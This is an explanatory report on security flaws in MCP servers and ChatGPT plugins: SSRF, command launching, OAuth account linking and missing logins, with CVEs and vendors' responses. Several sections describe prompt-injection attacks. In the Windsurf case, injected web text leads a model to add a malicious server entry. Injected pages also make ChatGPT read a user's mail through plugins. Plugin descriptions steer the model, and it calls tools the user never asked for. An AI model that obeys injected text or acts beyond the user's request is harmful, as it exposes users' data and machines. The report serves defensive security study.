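Google confirmed its flaw (CVE-2026-14540) at the end of July in an official CVE Program entry, *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), which credits Mohiuddin with the discovery. The MCP Toolbox for Databases also has a general tool for calling web services, which lets a caller supply part of the path in the address. Google's code cleaned up that input but did not restrict redirects after the request was sent.

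The toolbox automatically followed redirects, which are responses that tell the software making a request to try another address. Some websites have a page that redirects visitors to whatever address the request contains. If the permitted service had such a page, an attacker could use the path to send the toolbox there and have it redirected to an internal machine. Checking only the first address would not have prevented this, because that address was legitimate. According to Google's entry, the path could come from a malicious prompt or directly from an attacker.

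The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, and Google rated it 8.0 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the US government's record, repeats Google's rating and adds no separate assessment. Google knew of no attacks that had used the flaw.

Google had already repaired the same tool in May to stop a path from escaping the part of the website that the operator had permitted, according to the release notes *github googleapis/mcp-toolbox v1.3.0* (2026). Version 1.3.0 included that fix but was still vulnerable to the redirect, presumably because the fix checked only what the caller wrote. According to Stanciuc, the later repair added lists of allowed and blocked network addresses and a guard against domain names that change their address between the check and the connection.

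The details for the other four organisations come from Mohiuddin. He describes a JPMorgan server for searching documentation, with two tools that fetch pages. One checked the domain against a list of permitted ones, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so JPMorgan's version introduced the flaw. Mohiuddin rates the flaw as medium severity and writes that the bank's disclosure team confirmed it and deployed a fix.

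The researcher also writes that Weaviate now restricts certain settings to Google's own hosts, and that DINUM's server for the French open-data platform used to fetch addresses that other people had supplied. Neither organisation appears to have published its own advisory. These accounts seem plausible, but outsiders can compare the researcher's description with the owner's only in Google's case. The same caution applies to his statement that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have open findings.

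Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would all produce it. The five reports support the narrower claim that skilled teams make the mistake independently, but they can't show how common it is, because they come from a researcher who was looking for it. The JPMorgan case is especially persuasive, because a safe design was available and the flaw appeared only after the bank changed that design.

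### Checking the address actually contacted

Several developers have tried to prevent SSRF by checking the text of an address, which has worked about as poorly as comparing the beginnings of paths. The CKAN server, which searches open-data portals, accepted any address until its developer added a filter. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-53509*, the filter checked only the host name, the part of the address that identifies the machine, and an attacker could get past it with an alternative name for the local computer. After its first flaw, auth-fetch-mcp gained a check for private addresses, but the check missed one way of writing the loopback address, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026).

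Another server, mcp-searxng, checked the host name without looking up its IP address. According to GitLab's advisory, anyone who controls a domain can point it at a private address, so a name that looks public can lead to an internal machine.

The plugin should therefore look up the name and check the resulting numerical address. This check can still fail if the plugin looks the name up again when it connects. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the owner of the domain returns a harmless address for the check and an internal one for the connection. Syed's document requires the plugin to check the address it is about to contact at the moment of connection. It also advises against following redirects, and if a server does follow them, each new address must pass the same check.

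The document is a draft that one person submitted to the organisation that publishes many internet standards, and it has no official force. Its claim that the MCP specification contains no binding security requirements is overstated, because the specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs. However, that requirement is so general that a developer could honestly believe that checking the host name satisfies it. The document's technical advice is sound, and Google's fix takes a similar approach.

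If a plugin needs only a few services, a list of permitted hosts is safer than a list of forbidden addresses, for the same reason as with SQL keywords. The plugin still has to check redirects, as Google's case shows. A tool that reads arbitrary web pages can't use a list of permitted hosts, so it has to accept every public address and block the private ones. Neither approach stops a model from putting private data into the address of a public website.

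Syed also recommends limiting a server's outgoing connections in the operating system or container, separately from the plugin's own code. Such a limit applies however the address reached the plugin. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* describes a popular open-source server for the workplace programs Jira and Confluence. A header on the incoming request influenced where this server sent its own requests. Models don't normally write headers, so a developer who checked only the tool's arguments would have missed this flaw. The server also saved files to any folder given in a download path. Pluto's researchers combined the two flaws to run code on the server without logging in.

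## Commands run at launch: the dispute over local MCP servers

A host starts a local MCP server by running a command from its settings. An attacker who can edit those settings may therefore need only one flaw to run code, whereas Pluto's researchers needed two.

A remote MCP server is already running when a host connects to it over a network. A local server is a program on the host's own machine, and the host has to start it. The settings contain an entry for each local server, with the name of a program and the arguments to start it with. The entry for the imaginary shop's plugin might be:

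```
"shop": { "command": "python", "args": ["shop_server.py"] }
```

The host passes this command to the operating system, which starts the server as a new process. The host and server then communicate over standard input and standard output, the text channels a program normally has from the start. Model Context Protocol specifies that the host writes each message as one line to the server's input and reads the replies from its output. The specification calls this method the stdio transport. It needs no open network port, so strangers can't connect to the server.

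Developers who build a host can use one of MCP's official development kits to launch local servers. The kit runs the command without first checking that the program is an MCP server. It probably couldn't check, because the only reliable way to find out is to start the program and see whether it replies correctly. If the reply is wrong or missing, the kit reports an error, but by then the command has run and could, for example, have deleted a folder.

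This is harmless while the machine's owner writes the entry, since the owner can run any program anyway. It becomes command injection when somebody else can supply or change the entry, whether through a web form, a marketplace package or an edit by a model. Because the entry already holds a command, an attacker doesn't have to hide one in a value meant for something else, as was necessary with the Doris database name.

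### What OX Security found

The security company OX Security published its report on this mechanism on April 15, 2026, calling it a "critical, systemic" vulnerability in MCP. The researchers first noticed it in GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. Users could add their own local MCP server by supplying a command and its arguments. The researchers found that any command they entered ran on the machine hosting GPT Researcher, even when no MCP server started. They first blamed a LangChain adapter, then traced the behaviour to the official MCP kit underneath it.

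They then found the same weakness in many other products. Several had web pages where a user could configure a server. Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, accepted these settings from people who had not logged in.

Letta, a platform for building agents, offered only remote servers on its settings page. According to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the software behind that page also accepted local ones. The researchers changed a request in transit to Letta to specify a local server, and their command ran on the company's production machines.

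The developers of Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, had anticipated the risk. They permitted only certain programs and removed special characters from the input. The researchers bypassed both measures in one step, because one of the permitted programs has an option that makes it run another command. The developers of Anthropic's Git server had overlooked the same problem when they allowed a value to be interpreted as an option.

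OX Security's researchers reached code editors through prompt injection. In their attack on Windsurf, the victim copied a harmless-looking prompt from a website, which served different text when the editor fetched the page. The model followed that text and added an entry to the MCP settings file. Windsurf ran the new command immediately, without showing the user the change. OX calls this a "zero-click" attack, which slightly overstates it, since the victim has to visit the site and copy the prompt. *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* is also inconsistent about Cursor, another editor. It lists Cursor under zero-click attacks at the top of the page but later says that only Windsurf needed no interaction.

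Finally, the researchers submitted a test server with malicious behaviour to 11 marketplaces for MCP servers, and nine accepted it.

OX made more than 30 reports to developers and lists these CVEs:

| Product | CVE | How the command got in | Status in OX's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Web page | Reported |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Settings from a logged-in user | Patched |
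| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Web page, no login | Reported |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Web page, no login | Reported |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Web page, open registration | Patched |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Web page, no login | Reported |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-33224 | Web page, no login | Reported |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Way around a list of permitted commands | Warning |
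| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Prompt injection | Reported |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Altered connection type | Patched |

OX lists ten CVEs, but Bisheng and Jaaz have the same CVE number, so one of those two entries is presumably a mistake. Only three of the ten products had a patch. Langflow isn't on the list, although OX had reported the problem to its developers on January 11. The developers acknowledged the report on March 18.

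### Six platforms and 200,000 servers

The best evidence in the report is that the researchers ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers. The marketplace test is more limited evidence, since it shows that nine marketplaces published a malicious server but not that anybody installed it.

The larger numbers are much less certain. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes his own security product, OX found 7,374 servers through Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* describes 200,000 as an extrapolation from those roughly 7,000 servers on public addresses. OX's summary lists "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances" and doesn't explain the multiplier.

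Even the smaller number is somewhat uncertain, because Shodan can show that a machine runs a product with a known flaw, but often not whether its owner has added a login or turned off local servers. According to the blog post, the researchers took over thousands of public servers, but OX claims to have taken over only the six platforms.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* independently found 12,520 MCP services at 8,758 addresses. This count doesn't settle the matter because it covers only servers that answer MCP messages over the internet, which local servers don't do. The vulnerable programs in OX's report are mostly hosts that start local servers, and they may not answer MCP messages at all.

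The figure of 150 million downloads combines 73 million for the official Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers. Since LiteLLM and FastMCP both depend on the kit, one installation can count twice. A download also doesn't show whether the program lets an outsider choose a command.

### Who should check the command

OX argues that the official kits should restrict what they launch, because a change there would protect every program built on them. "Developers are not security engineers," its researchers told readers of the report, and they consider it unrealistic to expect tens of thousands of developers to discover the danger independently. They made four proposals to Anthropic:

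- The kit would launch only servers described in a manifest, a fixed declaration written in advance, rather than any command it receives.
- It would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers who want to build a command from changing input would have to turn on a setting with "dangerous" or "unsafe" in its name.
- Marketplaces would require a security manifest signed by a developer whose identity they had verified.

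Anthropic declined to change the design. Its reasons are known mainly through OX, because Anthropic published no statement and didn't answer VentureBeat's request for comment. After OX contacted it on January 7, 2026, Anthropic replied that running a command is an explicit part of how local servers work, and that "this design does represent a secure default". In another reply, quoted by ITPro, Anthropic said the report didn't describe a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the settings file. It also holds that developers who accept commands from outsiders are responsible for checking them.

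Other developers gave similar answers. LangChain said that application authors must validate untrusted input, and FastMCP pointed out that the specification calls for it to start a process. Cursor said that its users must approve any edit to the settings file. Google, by contrast, called the problem in its Gemini command-line tool a known issue, with no fix planned soon.

Outside opinion is divided. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* that the research exposed "a shocking gap". ARMO, another security company, accepts that the research is real but objects that ordinary developer tools have worked this way for years. For example, text files in a project folder can make an editor run commands when somebody opens the folder, or make a package manager run them during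 installation. Smimite, who used the report to audit his own company's MCP server, sees a narrower problem than the headline suggests, limited to hosts that accept launch settings from untrusted people.

### The arguments applied to each route

Anthropic's point about permission doesn't apply to web forms. A stranger who enters a command in GPT Researcher isn't changing a file on their own computer, and the owner of the machine never gets a chance to refuse. The point about the developer's responsibility is much stronger here, because the developer let visitors to a web page choose which program runs on a server. That would be dangerous with or without MCP.

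The kit also can't easily help in this case, because it receives the command as a string, and a string a stranger entered in a form is no different from one the developer wrote. The proposed setting would therefore have to apply to every launch, or to every command that isn't on some list. In OX's own example, a developer turns the setting on to start an ordinary Python program. If that became normal, many developers would probably copy the line without thinking.

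Letta's case supports OX better. Letta's settings page didn't offer local servers, so its developers evidently didn't intend to let customers start programs on its machines. If the kit had refused all local launches until a developer enabled them, the altered request would probably have failed. DocsGPT seems to have had the same problem. With this default, other developers would have to add one line of code to allow local launches, but they would apparently lose nothing else.

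Both sides can cite Flowise as evidence. The blogger at flyingpenguin considers it the most important case, because Flowise did what Anthropic says developers should do and still failed. But OX's proposal to block risky programs by default has the same weakness. The permitted program used to bypass Flowise's checks was `npx`, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages, and many MCP servers start with it. A kit that blocked `npx` would stop those servers from working, and one that allowed it would need to account for all of its options. According to VentureBeat, the strongest technical argument for Anthropic's side is that filtering commands would either break the transport or move the attack one layer down. That argument doesn't apply to manifests, which fix the whole command in advance, as long as an attacker can't write the manifest.

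User permission is a reasonable defence for an editor that asks for it. Cursor did and Windsurf didn't, so this part of the problem looks like a flaw in Windsurf. The maintainers of MCP had already addressed a closely related case, in which a host installs a local server with one click. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), a proposal that now has final status, requires such a host to show the exact command in full, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for the user to approve it. The rule applies to hosts, not to the kits, and it isn't clear that it covers a model editing the settings file directly. Delimarsky also concedes that users may approve a malicious command despite the warning.

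ARMO's argument applies here too. A model that can edit any file on a developer's computer has other ways to get a command to run, as Cyata showed with a Git repository's settings file, so restricting MCP launches would close only one route.

Marketplaces achieve very little by checking the launch command, because the user wants to run the server, the command can be ordinary, and the harmful code is in the package. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* likewise notes that a malicious server can already execute code "by virtue of being run". The signed manifests that OX proposes would at least show who published a package. A sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach, would reduce the damage if the publisher is dishonest.

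Anthropic is therefore right that launching a command is not a flaw in itself, and most of the vulnerable products needed their own fixes. OX is also right that the kits could make some mistakes harder to make, but its claim that one change would "instantly" protect everyone is too strong, because no single proposal on its list covers all the routes.

Developers can protect their software before the dispute is settled. OX advises them to keep outside input out of launch settings, or to let users choose only from commands the developer has written in advance. A public website that needs only remote servers should reject requests for local ones in the software that handles requests, not just on the page, because Letta's attackers bypassed the page. Running the host in a sandbox can limit the damage if these checks fail.

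### Changes since April

Anthropic's only visible concession was a change to its documentation. According to Head Topics' *Critical Design Flaw in Anthropic's Model Context Protocol*, about a week after OX's first report the company updated its security policy to recommend caution with MCP adapters, especially those that use stdio. Flyingpenguin's author complained that the update didn't change any code.

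The July 28 version of the specification keeps the launch mechanism and still defines stdio as communication with a "client-launched subprocess" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The project's security policy adds that the kits don't protect a host and a local server from each other, and that the transport "is not a sandbox". Anyone who runs local servers with reduced privileges has to enforce the separation themselves. However, Model Context Protocol lists the isolation of local processes among the topics that its security group shares with its transport group.

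Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July version as a whole moves security duties from the protocol to developers. If so, that is the opposite of what OX wanted. The decision is also no longer Anthropic's alone, because Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's fund a month before OX first contacted the company.

In September, OX and Anthropic had a similar disagreement over permissions. OX reported that when a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, chose "always allow" for a harmless file, that choice also let a malicious server obtain a sensitive one. Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour, according to Muncaster (2026) in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*. Muncaster also wrote that the April finding had left individual open-source projects to produce their own fixes.

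Anthropic's side later got some support from Noa Hen of the security company Alt Security, whose team had found dozens of flaws in MCP software. In November, Hen said the flaws came mainly from how developers had implemented MCP rather than from the protocol. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that many of those flaws still had no fix. OX could agree with Hen and still object to the kits, because its complaint is that the kits make such mistakes easy.

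## Account linking in ChatGPT plugins

ChatGPT plugins ran on their developers' own servers, so users never had to launch one with a command. The main risk came from the accounts users linked to them. A plugin that reads somebody's email or source code needs evidence that the owner agreed, preferably without receiving the owner's password.

### How OAuth links two accounts

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give one service limited access to their account on another. Buttons such as "Login with Facebook" use it. Suppose the imaginary shop offers a ChatGPT plugin, and a customer wants the assistant to see her orders.

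1. She clicks the install button in ChatGPT, which sends her browser to the shop's login page. The link contains a return address at ChatGPT and a random value called `state`. ChatGPT keeps a copy of this value with her browser session.
2. She logs in to the shop and approves the connection.
3. The shop sends her browser to the return address with the unchanged state and a code, a temporary secret that represents her approval.
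4. ChatGPT compares the state with its copy. If they match, it exchanges the code for an access token and includes the token in later calls to the plugin.

Anyone who obtains the code may be able to use the customer's account, so the shop must issue it for the right person and send it to the right address. The state value shows that the browser returning with a code is the one that began the process. Without this check, an attacker could put their own code in a link and have somebody else open it.

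*Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* (Carmel, 2024) describes what happened when ChatGPT and its plugins handled these checks incorrectly. Carmel works at Salt Labs, the security company Salt Security's research group, which found the flaws in 2023 and published them on March 13, 2024.

### What Salt Labs found

ChatGPT used a state value when somebody installed a plugin, but the value wasn't random, so an attacker could guess it. The attacker would write a plugin, begin installing it on their own account and obtain a code. They would then put the code in a link to ChatGPT and send it to a victim. If the victim clicked the link, ChatGPT installed the plugin in their account without asking for confirmation. The link led to ChatGPT's real website, so even a careful person had little reason to distrust it.

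The victim's ChatGPT was now connected to the attacker's account on the plugin. The attacker had also written the plugin, which could instruct ChatGPT to forward almost everything the victim typed, including any passwords. According to Carmel, many developers consider this kind of account mix-up harmless because the attacker has only given away access to their own account. He recommends preventing it with a random state value that the attacker can't guess. OpenAI fixed the flaw, but Carmel doesn't say how.

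The next flaw was in PluginLab, a framework that other companies used to build plugins. One of these plugins, AskTheCode, answered questions about a user's repositories on GitHub, a website where developers store source code. AskTheCode kept the user's GitHub credentials. To let ChatGPT connect to a user's AskTheCode account, PluginLab's server issued a code for whichever user identifier the request contained, without checking that the request came from that user. The identifier was a hash of the user's email address, so anyone who knew the address could calculate it.

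An attacker could therefore install AskTheCode on their own ChatGPT account, substitute the victim's identifier and ask ChatGPT to list the victim's private repositories. The victim didn't have to click anything. A better state value would not have helped, because the attacker had begun the installation themselves.

This is the same mistake as letting a customer look up any order by typing its number. Random identifiers would have made the attack harder, but the proper fix is to take the member's identity from their login session and ignore any identifier in the request. PluginLab fixed the flaw quickly and told Salt that it had investigated and found no compromised data. TechTarget reports that Salt's researchers saw no evidence of attacks either.

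SecurityWeek writes that an attacker could have taken control of the victim's GitHub account, which goes somewhat further than what Carmel demonstrated. Carmel took over an account on the plugin's website and used its stored credentials to read a private file. An attacker with that access could do whatever the plugin could do on GitHub, but wouldn't have the victim's GitHub password. SecurityWeek also treats AskTheCode as PluginLab's own product, whereas Carmel says the flaw was in the framework and affected dozens of plugins. PluginLab's fix protected all of them, and OX Security wanted a similar effect from a change to the MCP development kits.

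Salt Labs' last example was a charting plugin from Kesem AI. Its login page accepted any return address, so an attacker could send a victim a link with the attacker's website as the return address. When the victim opened the link, Kesem AI sent the code to the attacker, who could use it to take over the victim's account on the plugin.

The missing check was a comparison with the return address that ChatGPT used for this plugin. Carmel found the same flaw in several other plugins. Some compared only the domain, which wasn't enough because the return addresses of all ChatGPT plugins had the same domain and differed only in the path, which contained the plugin's identifier. An attacker could change the path to that of their own plugin and receive the code there. The fix is to require an exact match. Comparing only the beginning was also unreliable for file paths in Anthropic's Filesystem server.

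Salt reported the ChatGPT flaw to OpenAI in July 2023 and the other two to their developers in September, and published its findings after all three companies had fixed the flaws. Carmel also asked OpenAI to improve its documentation for plugin developers, which explained how to build the login but didn't emphasise checking the return address. The criticism seems fair, since several developers had independently left out the check.

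### A sound link and a forged request

These repairs help ensure that the right person links the right account, but they don't control what the model does with the account afterwards. Johann Rehberger's theft of an email in May 2023 used accounts that the user had linked properly. His *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, published on Embrace The Red, describes an earlier, milder version in which a user opened a web page in ChatGPT and text on the page caused it to search for flights with the Expedia plugin, although the user hadn't asked for any. Rehberger then looked for a plugin with more access and found Zapier's, which could read the user's mail.

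He named the attack cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery, a well-known attack on browsers. In the browser version, a web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The attacker can change something on that site but usually can't see the reply, because browsers keep the two sites' data apart. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* points out that in the plugin version, requests that only read data are dangerous too, because ChatGPT had several ways to send a plugin's data to an attacker's server. An assistant with more read access than its user's task requires can therefore disclose private data without changing anything.

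The login checks that were missing in Salt's cases would not have stopped this attack, because the user had connected the mailbox but had not asked ChatGPT to read it. The state value links a code to the browser that began the login, but ChatGPT had no similar way to link a tool call to a request from the user.

Zapier's fix partly provided this by requiring the user to confirm an action while logged in to Zapier. A confirmation link that didn't require a login would have been much weaker, because the injected text could have included an instruction for ChatGPT to open the link.

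OpenAI first responded by changing its plugin store criteria to say that it would reject plugins that took actions without asking the user to confirm them. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger doubts that OpenAI enforced this rule. He counted 445 approved plugins, of which 51 used OAuth and so probably acted on a user's behalf. He tested a few and found more that were vulnerable to the attack, but he doesn't say how many he tested, so his results can't show how common the problem was. One vulnerable plugin was Chat with Code, through which a web page could make all of a user's private GitHub repositories public. He had contacted OpenAI at least four times, with little response.

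A user wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT, using the Chat with Code plugin, had created a GitHub issue (an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs) without being asked. This seems to have been an accident rather than an attack. The case reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. A few hours later, OpenAI removed the plugin because it didn't ask for confirmation, but other plugins remained vulnerable.

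The confirmation rule may also have been too narrow. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) describes it as a requirement for requests that might alter a user's data. If that description is right, the rule wouldn't have covered the email theft, in which Zapier only read a message and WebPilot only opened a web address.

Rehberger wanted OpenAI to build protection into ChatGPT itself, so that users wouldn't have to depend on every plugin's developer. OpenAI later moved in that direction with custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that outside developers can configure and connect to other services. According to Carmel, ChatGPT warned users whenever a custom GPT sent data to another company. He considered this a major improvement on plugins, but not a complete solution.

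### A survey of the plugin store

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner studied the plugin store as a whole to learn how users, plugins and the platform could harm one another. They downloaded the manifests of 268 plugins on June 6, 2023, and added a few plugins later. They collected each plugin's privacy policy and its API specification, which lists the requests the plugin accepts. They read the manifests and specifications by hand, noting what each plugin did, what data it collected and whether users had to link an account.

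The researchers had already listed possible attacks, based partly on earlier work on phones, websites and smart-home devices. If a plugin looked capable of one, they installed it and tried the relevant function. They revised the list whenever they found a new kind of attack or learned that a listed one wasn't feasible.

The resulting framework groups attacks first by what the attacker wants, and then by the parties involved. It contains 16 goals, and the researchers found plugins capable of behaviour relevant to 12 of them:

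| Parties | Attacker's goal | Plugins |
|---|---|---|
| Plugins and users | Take over the user's machine | 2 |
| | Take over the user's account | 27 |
| | Collect the user's data | 35 |
| | Manipulate the user | 37 |
| | Refuse to serve the user | 2 |
| | Overload a plugin (the user attacks) | 1 |
| Plugins and the platform | Take over the platform or a session | 6 |
| | Divert requests meant for a plugin (the platform attacks) | 1 |
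| | Corrupt the model's training data | 1 |
| Plugins and other plugins | Take requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| | Take all requests on a topic | 14 |
| | Influence what another plugin receives | 2 |

These are counts of plugins with a risky capability, not of attacks. Iqbal and colleagues didn't attack anyone, and they stress that the behaviour they found might come from bugs or careless design. The 27 plugins that could in some way expose a user's account, for example, weren't necessarily built to steal accounts.

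Some plugins didn't use OAuth where they should have. ChatSSHPlug, which managed remote computers, asked users to enter their password or private key. Anyone who broke into the plugin's servers could then have logged in to those computers. The researchers recommend OAuth or something similar, so that users don't have to share these secrets.

A user who picks a malicious copy of a plugin can complete the OAuth login correctly and still give their data to an impostor. The store contained two plugins named Upskillr with identical code, hosted by different developers, one at upskillr.ai and the other at a product review website. The second plugin didn't respond when the researchers tried it, so they couldn't tell whether it was malicious.

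Other problems came from the descriptions that plugins supplied to the model. The description for AMZPRO, which wrote product listings for Amazon sellers, included an instruction to reply only in English. ChatGPT then answered an Urdu speaker in English throughout the session, although the user had only enabled the plugin and never used it. Expedia's description instructed ChatGPT to use its plugin for any travel question, and ChatGPT chose Expedia without asking when the researchers had also installed two competing travel plugins. In another test, a user asked to shop with Tira's own plugin, but ChatGPT sent the request to Jio, a third-party plugin that also covered Tira's shop.

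These developers did not need to break into anything, because the model treated advertising or a language preference as an instruction. The harm in these examples was small, but a malicious developer could have used the same method to receive data that the user meant for another plugin.

When the researchers reported their findings, OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers answered that the risks also affected users and plugins. The three largest counts in the table concern harm to users, which supports this answer. One plugin developer told the researchers that it had already reported a problem only OpenAI could fix, and that OpenAI had not fixed it.

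OpenAI began withdrawing plugins six days after Salt published its report. *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, says that from March 19, 2024, users could no longer install plugins or start new conversations with them, but could continue existing conversations until April 9. Actions, a similar feature in custom GPTs, took over the plugins' role.

### Reused consent in MCP proxies

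The login problems carried over to MCP, because MCP servers that require a login also use OAuth. One problem affects proxies, which are MCP servers that pass requests to another company's service. Suppose the imaginary shop's MCP server can add delivery dates to a customer's online calendar. Many assistants may connect to the shop's server, but the calendar company treats them all as one client, the shop, with a fixed identifier. Once a customer has approved the shop, the calendar company stores a cookie in her browser and doesn't ask her again.

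Model Context Protocol explains how an attacker can exploit this earlier approval. The attacker registers a new assistant with the shop's server and gives a return address on their own website. Some servers let anyone register an assistant automatically. The attacker sends the customer a link that begins the login for this assistant. When she opens it, the calendar company recognises the cookie and the shop's identifier and skips its approval page. The shop's server issues a code and sends it to the attacker's return address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use her calendar through the shop's server.

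The shop's server has to get the customer's approval for a new assistant before sending her to the calendar company, because only that server can detect that the request comes from a new assistant. An exact check of the return address doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker registered the address on record. A check at the calendar company doesn't stop it either, because the customer did approve the shop.

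The current rules require a proxy to keep a record of which clients each user has approved and to check it before contacting the outside service. For a new client, the proxy must show a page with the client's name, the access it wants and the return address. The return address must match the registered one exactly, with no wildcards. The proxy must also generate a random state value for every request, accept it only once and let it expire soon, for example after ten minutes. It may save this value only after the user approves the new client, because saving it earlier would let an attacker craft a request that skips the approval page.

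The July 2026 version of MCP deprecates this kind of automatic registration, but proxies that still support it remain exposed. A newer method lets a client identify itself with a web address where it publishes its details. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), this method alone doesn't stop one program on a user's computer from impersonating another, so the login page must clearly display the host name in the return address.

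The same document has binding rules for all MCP logins. Login servers must check that the whole return address matches a registered one, which would have prevented the flaw in Kesem AI's plugin. An MCP server must reject tokens issued for other services and must not forward the tokens it receives to other services. Otherwise, a token that a user gave one plugin might also work on another.

The specification requires proxies to use the state parameter but only recommends it for hosts. Hosts must use a related protection called PKCE, in which the host creates a secret at the start of the login and presents it when exchanging the code. A stolen code is therefore useless without the secret.

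PKCE probably wouldn't have been enough to prevent the installation flaw that Salt found in ChatGPT. The plugin's login server checks the secret, and in that attack the attacker controlled the plugin and could accept any secret. Only ChatGPT could have noticed that the victim hadn't begun the installation. Developers of hosts should therefore treat the check on the state parameter as mandatory, even though the specification doesn't. None of these rules protects an MCP server that has no login.

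## Servers that did not check who was calling

An MCP server should make two checks before it carries out a call. The first is authentication, which establishes who is calling, for example by verifying a password or an access token. The imaginary shop's server lacks authentication if it accepts refund requests without checking who sent them. The second is authorization, which determines what that caller may do. A server that recognises a customer but lets her refund somebody else's order lacks authorization.

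Developers may neglect both checks if they assume that a chat assistant makes every call. Tenable's *AI Security* describes an MCP tool as simply a function that can be called with messages in JSON-RPC, a text format for requests. Anyone who can reach a remote server can send those messages from a short script, bypassing the model's training to refuse harmful requests and any step that asks a user for approval.

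### Akamai's review of official servers

In the review that uncovered the Doris injection flaw, Akamai researchers built an automated, AI-supported tool to replicate about 300 official MCP servers and search them for flaws. They examined authentication, authorization and what the tools could do, but concentrated on how each server communicates with the database or service behind it. MCP requires access controls in general terms but leaves the details to developers, including how callers log in, where the server keeps its own credentials and what those credentials allow. Two of the three vulnerable servers the researchers describe had no login.

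One of these was StarTree's server for Apache Pinot, a database for fast queries on constantly arriving data. When the server communicated over HTTP, it accepted connections on every network address of its machine. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-49257 Detail*, any caller who could reach it could run SQL queries, create schemas and change table configurations.

SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49257* reports 14 exposed tools. The server forwarded every call to Pinot using its own credentials, so a stranger had all the permissions of the server's account. This is the confused deputy problem again, and Pinot couldn't have detected it because every request came from a trusted account.

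Akamai found that the server checked only that SQL queries began with `SELECT`, so a stranger could read any table that the server's account could read. Akamai also warns of a full remote takeover of the database. Read-only queries would not normally allow this, but the tools for changing schemas and tables make the warning more plausible.

Akamai contacted StarTree on September 30, 2025, and two weeks later the server gained an optional login through OAuth, the standard that ChatGPT plugins used to link accounts. Akamai lists versions up to 1.1.0 as affected. OSV's *CVE-2026-49257* (2026), published in June, includes every version up to 3.0.1, because the login was still off by default and the server stayed open unless an operator turned it on.

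The other server was for Alibaba RDS, a service that installs and runs databases for its customers. One component of the server helps a model find the right table for a question. Its only tool, `get_table_struct`, compares the caller's text with stored descriptions of tables and returns the closest matches. The component required no login and accepted connections on every network address, so a stranger could use it to collect table names, table structures and possibly other sensitive details. This wouldn't reveal the rows in the tables, but it could help someone plan a further attack.

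After eight days, Alibaba decided against a fix and categorised the report as "not applicable". Akamai then took the report to the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and companies coordinate disclosure. A CVE record appeared in July 2026, eight months after Alibaba's refusal. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-9680* (2026) lists Alibaba as the organisation that assigned the number.

| | Apache Pinot server | Alibaba RDS server |
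|---|---|---|
| CVE | CVE-2026-49257 | CVE-2026-9680 |
| Missing check | Login, off by default | Login, absent from one component |
| What a stranger could do | Read tables, create schemas, change table settings | Read descriptions of tables |
| Severity score | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| First response | Optional login after two weeks | No fix |

The scores differ mainly because of what an attacker could reach through each server. Both scores are for an attacker who has no account and needs no help from a user. Pinot's score is based on the possibility of serious damage to the data, while Alibaba's is based on an attacker being able to read a limited amount and change nothing.

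Alibaba's record attributes the flaw to the server's default of listening on all network addresses, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). Akamai attributes it to the missing login. These explanations lead to different repairs. Other machines cannot directly connect to a server that listens only on the loopback address, but Tenable describes how an attacker can use DNS rebinding to reach a server through a browser. After a user opens the attacker's web page, the attacker points the page's domain name to the MCP server. The browser treats the page and the server as one website, so the page's code can read the server's replies. A login would still protect the server if the page had no valid credentials.

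Akamai calls the three vulnerable servers representative of a broader problem. They may be, but its report doesn't give the number of servers without a login or estimate how many flaws the tool missed. Akamai's advice, which doesn't depend on those numbers, is to require a login for every connection, validate all arguments on the server, and give the server's own account as few permissions as possible.

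### Automatic login in Langflow

Langflow, one of the products in OX Security's report, can make users' workflows available to assistants as MCP tools. Its `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN` setting signed visitors in without a password as a superuser, an administrator with full permissions. The setting was on by default, despite a warning in its code description that it "should only be used in development environments".

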